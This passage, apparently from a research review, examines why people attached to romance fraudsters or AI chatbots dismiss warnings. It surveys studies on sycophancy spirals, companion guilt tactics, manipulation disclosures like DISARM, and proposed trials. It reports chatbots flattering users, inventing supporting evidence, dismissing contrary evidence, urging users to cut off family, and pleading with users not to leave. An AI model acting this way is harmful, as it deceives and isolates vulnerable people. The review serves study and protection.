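In pre-emptive discrediting, a deceiver predicts that other people will call it a fraud and gives an innocent reason why they would. The nurse might write that the man's bank is sure to warn him about her, because banks warn everyone who sends money abroad. This changes how he interprets the bank's warning, unlike a cover story, which gives him answers to the bank's questions.

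Some invented numbers show how well this could work. Suppose the man is 95% sure that the nurse is honest. He would then expect 1,900 honest partners and 100 fraudsters in 2,000 cases like his. Suppose he also thinks that banks would warn customers about 5% of the honest partners and 90% of the fraudsters, which makes 95 warnings about honest people and 90 about fraudsters. Once a warning arrives, he should be only about 51% sure that the nurse is honest (95 out of 185, by Bayes' rule).

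| What the man assumes | Warnings in honest cases | Warnings in frauds | His trust after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks rarely warn about honest partners | 5% | 90% | 51% |
| Banks warn nearly everyone, as the nurse said | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Also, few fraudsters would predict the warning correctly | 80% | 30% | 98% |

In the second row, the nurse's explanation has made the warning almost worthless as evidence. In the third, the man is impressed that she predicted the warning, so it makes him trust her more. Aliyah, the student whose fraudster told her which warning her bank would show, had much the same experience.

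Repeating the warning would help very little. Under the assumptions in the second row, ten separate warnings would lower his trust only to about 85%. If the nurse had never mentioned the warnings, two would have lowered it to below 6%.

The man's arithmetic is sound, but he got his assumptions from the nurse. The assumption that banks warn nearly everyone may be close to true, since many banks show warnings on ordinary payments. The other assumption is much worse, because a fraudster who has dealt with many banks knows what they will say and has a strong reason to say it first, while an honest partner has little reason to bring it up. If the man thought that 90% of fraudsters and 10% of honest partners would correctly predict a warning, the same prediction would lower his trust to about 68%. His sister could therefore use the prediction as evidence against the nurse by asking why the nurse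 had expected the bank to be suspicious.

Nobody seems to have measured what fraud victims assume about warnings, so the example shows only that someone can reason correctly and still dismiss a good warning. A chatbot can produce the same effect without a criminal behind it. In the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, one participant showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims to sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something others had "worked very hard to suppress". After that, anyone who objected could seem to be part of the suppression. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, cites a similar press report in which a mother said a chatbot had told her son that his parents were dangerous.

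### How agreement alone can mislead

False beliefs can also grow when a chatbot has no deception to maintain but agrees with the user too often. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She starts out undecided between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe (true in the simulation) and that they are dangerous.

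In each round of conversation, the user states one of the two claims, picking it at random in proportion to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. The user then updates her belief.

An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just made, whichever claim that is, and invents evidence if necessary. The user doesn't know this and treats every reply as an honest random pick. If chance evidence makes her lean the wrong way early on, she will voice the false claim more often, get more support for it and lean further.

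Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic ones. At every level above zero, starting at one reply in ten, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

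| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Spirals if the chatbot can invent evidence | Spirals if it reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | under 1% |
| Half | up to about 31% | up to about 6% |
| All | 50% | up to about 15% |

Chandra and colleagues report the 50% figure. The other figures follow from the rules of their model, and are upper limits because they are for conversations that run past 100 rounds. Earlier research they cite found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of replies across a range of leading models.

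Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but the last column shows that at least one of the two pieces of evidence suggests otherwise 64% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough, because a chatbot that never lies can usually find something true to support a false belief, such as a report of one child's severe allergic reaction.

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic this one is. She estimates this from its replies while learning about vaccines. If it agrees with her nearly every time, she soon notices and stops relying on it. If at most half its replies are sycophantic, it is informative enough that she keeps listening, and she is sometimes misled. A sycophantic chatbot that says only true things is harder for her to detect than one that makes things up, so it does her more harm.

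A few forewarned users therefore still become deluded. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that the chart of results for these users stops at 1.5%, while the chart for users without a warning goes up to 60%. If half the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the warning cuts the risk from perhaps 30% to under 1.5%. Chandra and colleagues stress that the remaining risk would still matter across hundreds of millions of users. But their model is better evidence for warning people early than for giving up on warnings.

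The forewarned user, however, gets her warning before the first message, while people who are already attached get theirs months later. An ideal reasoner could still review every message, discount the flattery and reach the same conclusion as if she had been warned early. But most people remember what they concluded, not each message that led them there. For a late warning to work this way, someone may have to go through the chat log with the person and ask what they had said just before each striking reply.

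In the model, a forewarned user of a very sycophantic chatbot also ends up close to where she started, at 50-50, because she has learned to ignore the chatbot but has no other source of information. A real user might have a doctor or a sister to ask, if she still talks to them.

Real conversations show influence in both directions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of chat logs from people who had been through such spirals, found that 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. This supports the feedback loop, but it can't show what the same users would have believed after talking to a more impartial chatbot.

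Some people recognise a chatbot's flattery and carry on anyway. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He and Allan Brooks, the Canadian who thought he had invented a new kind of mathematics, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept going. In a study that Chandra and colleagues cite, one user described a sycophantic chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Similarly, in a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy labels changed how people saw a chatbot but not its influence on them. An ideal reasoner who wanted only the truth would not behave like this. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends models of such a reasoner by giving the user biases and a love of flattery, so that the user's opinion can settle on either the objective view or the delusional one.

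### What the person would lose

One user in the chat-log study told the chatbot "you're just an AI" and considered that it might have lied. The user stayed anyway, explaining that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Better evidence would have helped this person little, because they had already allowed for the deception and forgiven it.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions form attachments in the full psychological sense. They seek closeness, feel distress at separation, turn to the companion for comfort, and draw confidence from it to do other things, though he considers the evidence for this last behavior the most tentative. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member.

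According to De Freitas, a user who leaves such a companion both loses a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need care. In an audit of five major companion platforms, all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people in the conversation longer, even in a sample from the general population, most of whom presumably had no bond with the companion.

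Human fraudsters use guilt in the same way. Kevin, a fraud victim interviewed for Which?, doubted a woman he had met on a dating site and tested her on obscure 1980s indie bands, but she always seemed to have the answer. When he asked whether she was genuine, she said he was making her cry, and he felt guilty. He later sent her £550 for a flight. Making someone feel guilty for asking could keep them from checking even when they have good reason to.

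In the chat logs, affection and long conversations seem to go together. Moore and colleagues compared messages across 4,761 conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience.

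These are correlations, and a user who is already enjoying a conversation may be more likely both to continue it and to say something affectionate. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human majority about 78% of the time in a test sample. Among messages whose model the researchers could identify, most came from the now-retired GPT-4o. However, *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people with similar experiences and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of these spirals.

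The logs also show that users endorsed delusions only about 40% as often as usual shortly after expressing romantic interest. They had both strong bonds and false beliefs, but tended to express them at different times. A helper who reads only the false claims could therefore miss much of what keeps the person talking to the agent.

The false belief can also be part of the bond. Morrin and colleagues analysed reports to the Human Line Project and found 102 people who appeared to have delusions, 47 of whom believed that an AI was conscious. To someone who believes this, ending the conversation could feel like abandoning a friend, and James's plan to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI would make sense. Correcting the belief might relieve such a person of their feeling of duty to the AI, but the Replika user knew that the companion was a program and still worried about it.

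### Intermittent reward and isolation

People can become strongly attached to someone who mistreats them. Psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter called this traumatic bonding and attributed it to an imbalance of power and to abuse that alternates with kindness. The kindness relieves distress that the abuser caused, and victims keep waiting for it because they can't predict when it will come.

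In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993), Dutton and Painter assessed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months later, the women's attachment had fallen by only about 27%. Attachment was stronger where the abuse had been more intermittent and the power imbalance greater. The women had already left, and presumably most knew how their partners had treated them, so false beliefs are unlikely to explain why so much of the attachment remained.

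A romance fraudster can easily create a pattern of unpredictable rewards by disappearing for two days after a refused payment and then returning with an apology. A sycophantic chatbot fits this pattern less well because it is warm nearly all the time. But an update can make a companion suddenly cold, and De Freitas notes that people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious and seek closeness more intensely. Unpredictable rewards may not be necessary, though. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, although nobody had mistreated them.

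Isolation makes leaving a chatbot a greater loss. Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, and *Lost in Delusion* lists a case in which a chatbot encouraged someone with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were helping. Someone who has done this has fewer people to warn them and fewer people to turn to after leaving. It is therefore hard to tell from case histories whether isolated people stay because they lack evidence against the chatbot or because they would lose too much by leaving.

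### Shame and sunk costs

Accepting a warning also changes how people see what they have already done. A man who has sent the nurse £30,000 can think of it as an investment in a marriage while he believes in her, but if he stops, he has to tell his family that he gave it to a stranger. Francesca, who lost £5,000 in a romance scam, told Which?'s researchers that she had hidden the relationship from her family because she didn't want them to think she was desperate.

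People are also reluctant to give up on something they have already paid for, even though they can't get the money back by continuing. Arkes and Blumer tested this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by giving randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to more plays than those who had paid less. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half, which suggests that the effect of a past payment can fade. A fraudster can renew the effect by asking for small new payments.

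The participants in the chat-log study had often invested work and hope as well as affection. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals, and Moore and colleagues say that many of their participants took part in this research. The interviewees had often started with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Some had publicised their discoveries or pursued patents. Several had come to see the chatbot as sentient, and some had formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for.

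The interview poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), lists rejecting family members' concerns among its findings. One participant described the appeal as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". A relative who disproves the discovery also takes away the prospect of being remembered and seen. Another participant had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and one refused to stop using chatbots because they made work much more productive.

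The interviews support both explanations. The chatbot had become an intellectual authority for some people, so they may have thought their families less qualified to judge. It had also given them recognition they badly wanted. But the interviewees were looking back on an experience they now described as a delusion, and people often explain their past behaviour differently than they would have at the time.

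### Does disproof strengthen a belief?

The theory of cognitive dissonance connects the two explanations. According to this theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their past actions, and they reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. The man with the nurse can't undo his payments, but he can decide that the bank is wrong. Which? used the theory to explain why victims in its interviews had pushed doubts aside, although the interviews did not measure dissonance.

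The most famous evidence comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their hired observers infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from a Chicago suburb who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, members who had waited together became more committed, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began to seek converts. If people generally react this way, a relative who proves that the nurse is a fraud may make matters worse.

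Thomas Kelly challenges this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered, for example by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Even if members became more committed that night, the researchers may have helped cause that.

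Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and claimed for decades to receive messages from other worlds. She seems to have given up her prediction of a flood on a particular date but kept the beliefs that led to it. Similarly, someone who accepts that the nurse is a fraud could still be ready to believe in the next person who writes to them.

Other evidence on dissonance is mixed. In *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a church whose members spent six weeks in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert people. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment across 39 laboratories in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, but they did not move further when the students had freely chosen to write it,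 although the theory predicts they would.

This evidence gives helpers little reason to fear that clear disproof will usually strengthen a belief. People can explain a failure away, as Micky Small did after the beach, but a second failure ended her belief. Showing someone weak evidence is the greater risk, because the agent can explain it away and then seem more reliable than before.

### What a helper should do

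If the problem is belief, a helper should look for evidence that the agent hasn't already explained away. A bank's standard warning is a poor choice because the agent can easily predict it. Better evidence would be identical love letters sent to two victims, or the identity of the real owner of the nurse's photographs. The sister could ask her brother to say in advance what he would expect to happen if the nurse were a fraud, then check it with him. He would then be judging the result by a standard he had set himself, before the nurse could suggest a different one.

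If the problem is loss, the helper should first make leaving easier. The sister could promise not to tell the rest of the family about the money, spend the evenings with her brother when he usually writes to the nurse, and let him grieve for her. Someone who feels responsible for an AI companion might need reassurance that nobody will suffer if the conversation ends. If this explanation is right, such help could reduce contact even before the person changes their mind.

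The two approaches conflict over timing. If the sister thinks her brother lacks evidence, she should show it to him quickly, before the nurse tells him to expect it. If she thinks he can't face the loss, she should wait until he has company and a way to save face. Waiting too long gives the nurse time to prepare him, but if his sister acts too soon, he may reject good evidence because he has nothing else to rely on.

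Katie's case gives some support for acting quickly. She had lost £4,000 to a man she met online when she was lonely during lockdown. In January 2021, her brother found out, became suspicious and messaged the man. The man blocked Katie, and she knew at once that he had deceived her. She told Which?'s researchers that it "felt like a bereavement", and that she could not sleep or eat. Her attachment made the discovery very painful but did not stop her from recognising the fraud. Her brother's message worked because the man cut contact, which an AI agent would not need to do.

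### A test that would separate the explanations

A trial could randomly assign attached users to receive new evidence of the deception, help with the loss, both, or neither. The evidence might be that the companion had sent the same supposedly private confession to other users. The help might be regular company and a conversation about how to say goodbye. Researchers would need to track separately, for months, whether users still believed the companion and whether they still contacted it.

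If people stay because they believe the companion, the evidence should reduce both belief and contact, while company alone should do little. If they stay because they don't want to lose the companion, people who see the evidence may accept it and keep talking to the companion, while those who receive company should talk to it less. A third possibility is that people can't accept the evidence until they have someone else to turn to. Evidence would then work much better with company than without it, and the order in which helpers offered the two would matter a great deal.

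Another trial could start before the attachment forms. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures how chatbots reinforce one-sided bonds, points out that a chatbot can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or seek a closer bond than the user wants without agreeing to anything false. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that does one of these, both or neither for several weeks, have every chatbot make the same harmless false claim, and then give everyone the same warning. The results would favour the explanation based on belief if users of the agreeable chatbot dismissed the warning most, and the explanation based on loss if users of the bond-seeking one did.

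De Freitas also predicts that guilt appeals will hold people longer if researchers have first made them more attached, which the same trial could test. If he is right, the affectionate chatbot's users should be slower to leave when it asks them to stay, including those who have accepted the warning.

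## Do warnings work against a manipulative AI?

Warnings can weaken an AI's influence on people who have just started talking to it. In experiments from 2026, they worked better against an AI that argued with people than against one that flattered them. However, participants talked to the AI for only minutes. The results suggest which warnings are worth trying with someone who has trusted an AI for months, but they don't show whether any would work.

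### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 2,610 adults to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. Each conversation lasted eight turns.

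One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest warning also said that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

Both banners about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). People who saw a banner still felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot as those who saw no label. The banners also did not reliably change how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

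Like the letter in the American postal trial, the sycophancy banners tested by Ibrahim and colleagues may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. The researchers conclude that labels can change how people see an AI without reducing its influence. But only one of their four tests of whether the banners reduced the chatbot's influence ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, which they had decided before the experiment would be large enough to matter. The strongest banner also lowered people's view of the chatbot's objectivity and their belief that they were right by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.09 standard deviations, though only the larger figure was statistically significant.

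If the gap is real, one possible reason is that flattery works by making people feel understood. The banners gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot but didn't change that feeling. Another possible reason is that people accept that flattery sways others but don't think it sways them.

Warnings can also fail because a sycophantic chatbot mostly repeats the user's own view, which leaves the user little to discount. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank options in a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Mistakes in people's own rankings spread into the AI's advice and made their final answers worse. Training people to prompt the AI, with a focus on sycophancy for some participants, made the AI copy wrong rankings less often but did not stop the mistakes from spreading.

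A flattering AI can also mislead by omission, as in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their answers over three rounds. The paper argues that sycophantic AI tends to leave out examples that would contradict the user's guess, so the user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Warning users about this doesn't give them the missing examples.

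### General and specific warnings

A short warning worked better before a political argument. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the participant's initial view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle.

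Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned the AI's aim, for example that it "was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" that the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

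Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. They did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so they do not seem to have made people suspicious of everything an AI writes.

The figure of 48% depends on how the researchers combined the results. They calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument, then averaged these, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning changed their attitudes by about eight points on average, and warnings reduced that change by about two points, or roughly a quarter. Some of the eight points may not be persuasion, though, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. In that case, the warnings removed a larger share of the AI's real influence.

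Naming the AI's aim in the warning made no detectable difference to its effect. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. However, the groups were small, so the published statistics don't rule out an extra benefit of about three points, which would nearly double the effect of the general warning.

The AI's aim was also easy to guess, because people soon notice when an AI keeps arguing for the death penalty. The man with the nurse would learn much more from being told his agent's aim, since the agent may be affectionate for eight months before it mentions money.

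### Warnings during the conversation

An agent with a less obvious aim gives a better test of specific warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a real-time disclosure, a notice during a conversation that names the manipulative tactic the AI has just used. The 488 participants asked for advice from an agent with a hidden, harmful aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the agent might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

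All participants sent the agent seven to ten messages, and 238 of them had an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, it added a small tag to each manipulative reply showing the kind of pressure.

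A user who wanted to know more could click on the reply. DISARM then highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be influencing the user and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics and aims found so far. It also described what a healthier version of the assistant would have done.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their belief shift towards the AI's aim averaged 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. People who saw the disclosures also had much less faith in the agent's good intentions, and their intention to act on its advice fell from 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

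Before each reply, the agent planned which tactic and aim to use, if any, and DISARM took its tags from this plan. A bank, a relative or a security company would not have access to the plans of a fraudster's agent. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an LLM's labels matched theirs little better than chance. The result therefore shows what disclosure can do when it is based on very good information, but not how well AI detectors would do in real use.

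It is also unclear which part of DISARM worked, because participants got the notice, tags, explanations and summary together. The notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning and might have produced much of the effect on its own. The agent was also easier to resist than many deceivers would be, because it had instructions to back off when a participant pushed back.

Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from DISARM's users into 16 kinds of response, which they grouped into five categories. A few messages fit more than one.

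| How the user responded | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Thanking the agent for its help |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Redirecting the agent | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Showing disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | "I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenging the agent's motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

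People whose messages showed less resistance tended to move further towards the agent's aim. They may have been easier to persuade from the start, so this doesn't prove that pushing back protected the others. The large share of messages without resistance is less worrying than it looks, because participants had three exchanges with the agent before the first notice, and about 37% of the messages therefore came before they had seen any disclosure. The researchers did not classify the messages of people without DISARM, so the results don't show whether DISARM made users push back more.

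Participants in this study couldn't leave before sending seven messages, so it couldn't measure whether a disclosure would make people stop writing, which would be the best response for the man with the nurse. Smith and colleagues also worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative agent.

Another experiment, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), directly compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten set points. At one of these, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than another nearby. Some participants read a briefing on such tactics beforehand. Others had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked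 when a separate AI model detected a tactic.

Participants without any help went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. Alerts from the dog cut this to 53.7%, while the briefings made no significant difference. Participants who had to write a reply to each alert before continuing went along 63.0% of the time, which was not a clear improvement either. The five groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from the briefings. Its evidence that well-timed alerts can work is stronger than its evidence that early warnings don't.

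The alerts changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Overall, participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages, which paired a compliment with a suggestion, and accepted the suggestion in 77% of them. Some of those suggestions may have been good, though.

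### Feedback the AI doesn't control

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an LLM adviser. Unlike questions about a quarrel or the death penalty, these have correct answers that people can look up. Participants didn't know that the adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

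The third of their four experiments is the most relevant here. The adviser argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions with some participants, and for the wrong answer to all four with others. Half the participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants the adviser talked out of their correct answer to that question.

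| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Always right | 38% | 67% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. People resisted some of its false answers but did not trust it any less on the next question. When feedback showed them its mistakes, far fewer followed it.

Feedback also made a previously accurate adviser more dangerous. That adviser persuaded 67% of people to give up a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. A fraudster could exploit this by being right about small things first, for example by paying out a small "profit" before asking for a large investment. Relatives who advise someone to test an agent should therefore suggest testing the claim that matters, because the person may trust the agent more if it passes an easier test.

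Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth and last question was one that participants had been least confident about, and the adviser was right about it half the time. An adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded 89% of participants without feedback and 61% with it, although those with feedback rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

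They also couldn't tell whether the adviser was mistaken or deceiving them, rating the two about equally likely. This matters for someone attached to an agent because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a lie.

All participants in these first experiments received a warning of sorts, in instructions that said the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Jones and colleagues didn't test what would happen without this warning, but it wasn't enough to protect participants who got no feedback.

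In the experiment, participants saw the right answer on the screen from an authoritative source and had no reason to doubt it. Feedback is rarely so clear outside the laboratory. ChatGPT reassured both Chad Nicholls and Micky Small after events had contradicted it. A helper can come closest to the experiment's clear feedback by finding a claim that will soon prove true or false, such as a promised visit, and a way to check it without using the agent.

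### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can isolate why some interventions worked better.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What users received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told them they had been right | A banner throughout | No reliable change in feeling right or willingness to make amends |
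| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against their political view | A warning beforehand | 48% less attitude change |
| Smith and colleagues | Steered them towards a hidden aim | Each tactic named, from the third reply | 78% less belief shift |
| Jones and colleagues | Argued for a wrong answer | The right answer after each conversation | 21% persuaded, against 48% without feedback |

Timing alone can't explain which warnings worked. The banners about sycophancy were visible during every message and had little effect, while Orchinik and Rand's warning appeared only once, before the conversation, and worked. The dog's alerts suggest that timing still matters when a chatbot mixes manipulation with useful advice, because even a briefed user must notice each tactic when it appears.

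Specific warnings may be better than general ones, but the evidence is weak. DISARM was the most specific intervention and was followed by the largest reduction. But it was also more prominent than the others, and it dealt with beliefs that participants held with little confidence. Such beliefs may be easier to influence in either direction than views on immigration or gun control. The only direct comparison, between warnings that stated the AI's aim and warnings that did not, found no detectable difference.

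Whether the AI flatters or argues probably matters more. People who learn that an AI is trying to persuade them can discount its arguments, but they will find it harder to discount a chatbot that agrees with them. The topic alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite another experiment in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident about politics. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, an adviser that flattered people in its first message was also more likely to win them over.

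The warnings also differed in what people had to do to heed them. In the political experiments, as with DISARM, people who heeded the warning could keep the opinion they started with. But people who heeded a banner about sycophancy had to consider that they had treated someone badly and might owe an apology. Someone attached to a deceptive agent is in this harder position, because they already hold the false belief and have to give it up. The most encouraging results therefore come from the situations least like theirs.

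### The missing trial

None of these experiments tested warning users after they had become attached to an AI. The longest exposure was five short conversations in one session, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that months of real use could have very different effects. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that the effects of manipulative LLM replies were still present after a week, and that people with repeated exposure recovered less. These findings are a reason to expect late warnings to be weaker, though they don't test this.

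A suitable trial would give the same warning to different people at different times. Researchers could tell adults that the study might involve temporary deception, then ask them to talk to a new AI companion every weekday for eight weeks. From the fifth week, the companion would try to persuade them to put $20 of their study pay into a worthless savings scheme. The researchers would return the money at the end.

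The proposed experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read a warning before their first conversation, and the second would read the same warning at the end of week four. The third would get real-time disclosures from week five on, and the fourth would learn the truth only at the end of the experiment. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the timing of the warning matters.

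An early warning might work by preventing attachment from forming. To find out how a late warning affects people who are already attached, researchers would have to measure everyone's attachment at the end of the fourth week, just before the late warning. They could then compare warned and unwarned people who had been equally attached.

The trial should track all four parts of detachment: whether people pay the $20 (the harmful act), whether they still believe the companion's claims, whether they keep talking to it, and whether they have gone back to it or to a similar chatbot three months later. Participants must be free to stop talking to the companion at any time without losing pay. Researchers should still follow up with those who stop, because leaving is one of the outcomes.

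Such a trial would be large but feasible. Suppose 30% of people pay after an early warning and 40% after a late one. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 355 people in each group. Hwang and colleagues lost roughly a quarter of their participants in four weeks. If a quarter dropped out of this trial's follow-up too, researchers would need to recruit about 475 people per group, or 1,900 in all. That is slightly fewer than Kirk and colleagues had in their trial of warm and cool AIs.

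If the late warning worked almost as well as the early one, families could worry less about not having warned someone sooner. If it were much less effective, banks and chatbot companies would have a strong reason to warn people at first contact, before any signs of harm.

Such a trial would be ethically difficult because the researchers would be encouraging people to grow attached to something that deceives them. They could reduce this problem by recruiting people who already have an AI companion that makes false claims, such as that it suffers when they are away. This would avoid creating new bonds or new lies. The researchers would give everyone a truthful explanation and randomize only who got it first. But people who volunteer may already doubt their companion, and a responsible researcher would exclude anyone at risk of psychosis or suicide. The trial would then leave out some of the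 people who most need an effective warning.

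## Does forced separation free people or drive them back?

A warning leaves the person free to keep talking to the agent. A frightened family may want to go further, by taking the person's phone away or persuading a company to delete the agent. Supporters of forced separation think people can reconsider an agent's claims only when it is no longer there to answer every doubt. Opponents expect force to confirm whatever the agent has said about the family and to send the person back more committed. Parents whose adult children had joined controversial religious groups faced the same choice in the 1970s, and researchers have studied what happened to some of those children.

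### Deprogramming

Ted Patrick, who worked on community relations for California governor Ronald Reagan, coined the term "deprogramming" in 1971, after a group called the Children of God tried to recruit his son and nephew. He concluded that such groups were programming their members and that only force could undo it. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how parents or deprogrammers seized the member, drove to a place they had prepared, and argued there until the member gave up the group's beliefs or escaped. Some deprogrammers insulted the group's leader to provoke a reaction, while others relied on conversation. A five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member, which may be the only one a researcher has studied closely, involved coercion only for a moment at the start.

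Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly gave parents temporary legal control over adult children in these groups. One organisation in Arizona used such orders to remove more than 70 people in just over a year. A California appeals court rejected such orders in 1977, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Singapore's restriction orders also override an adult's choice for a limited time, but they cover only the person's money.

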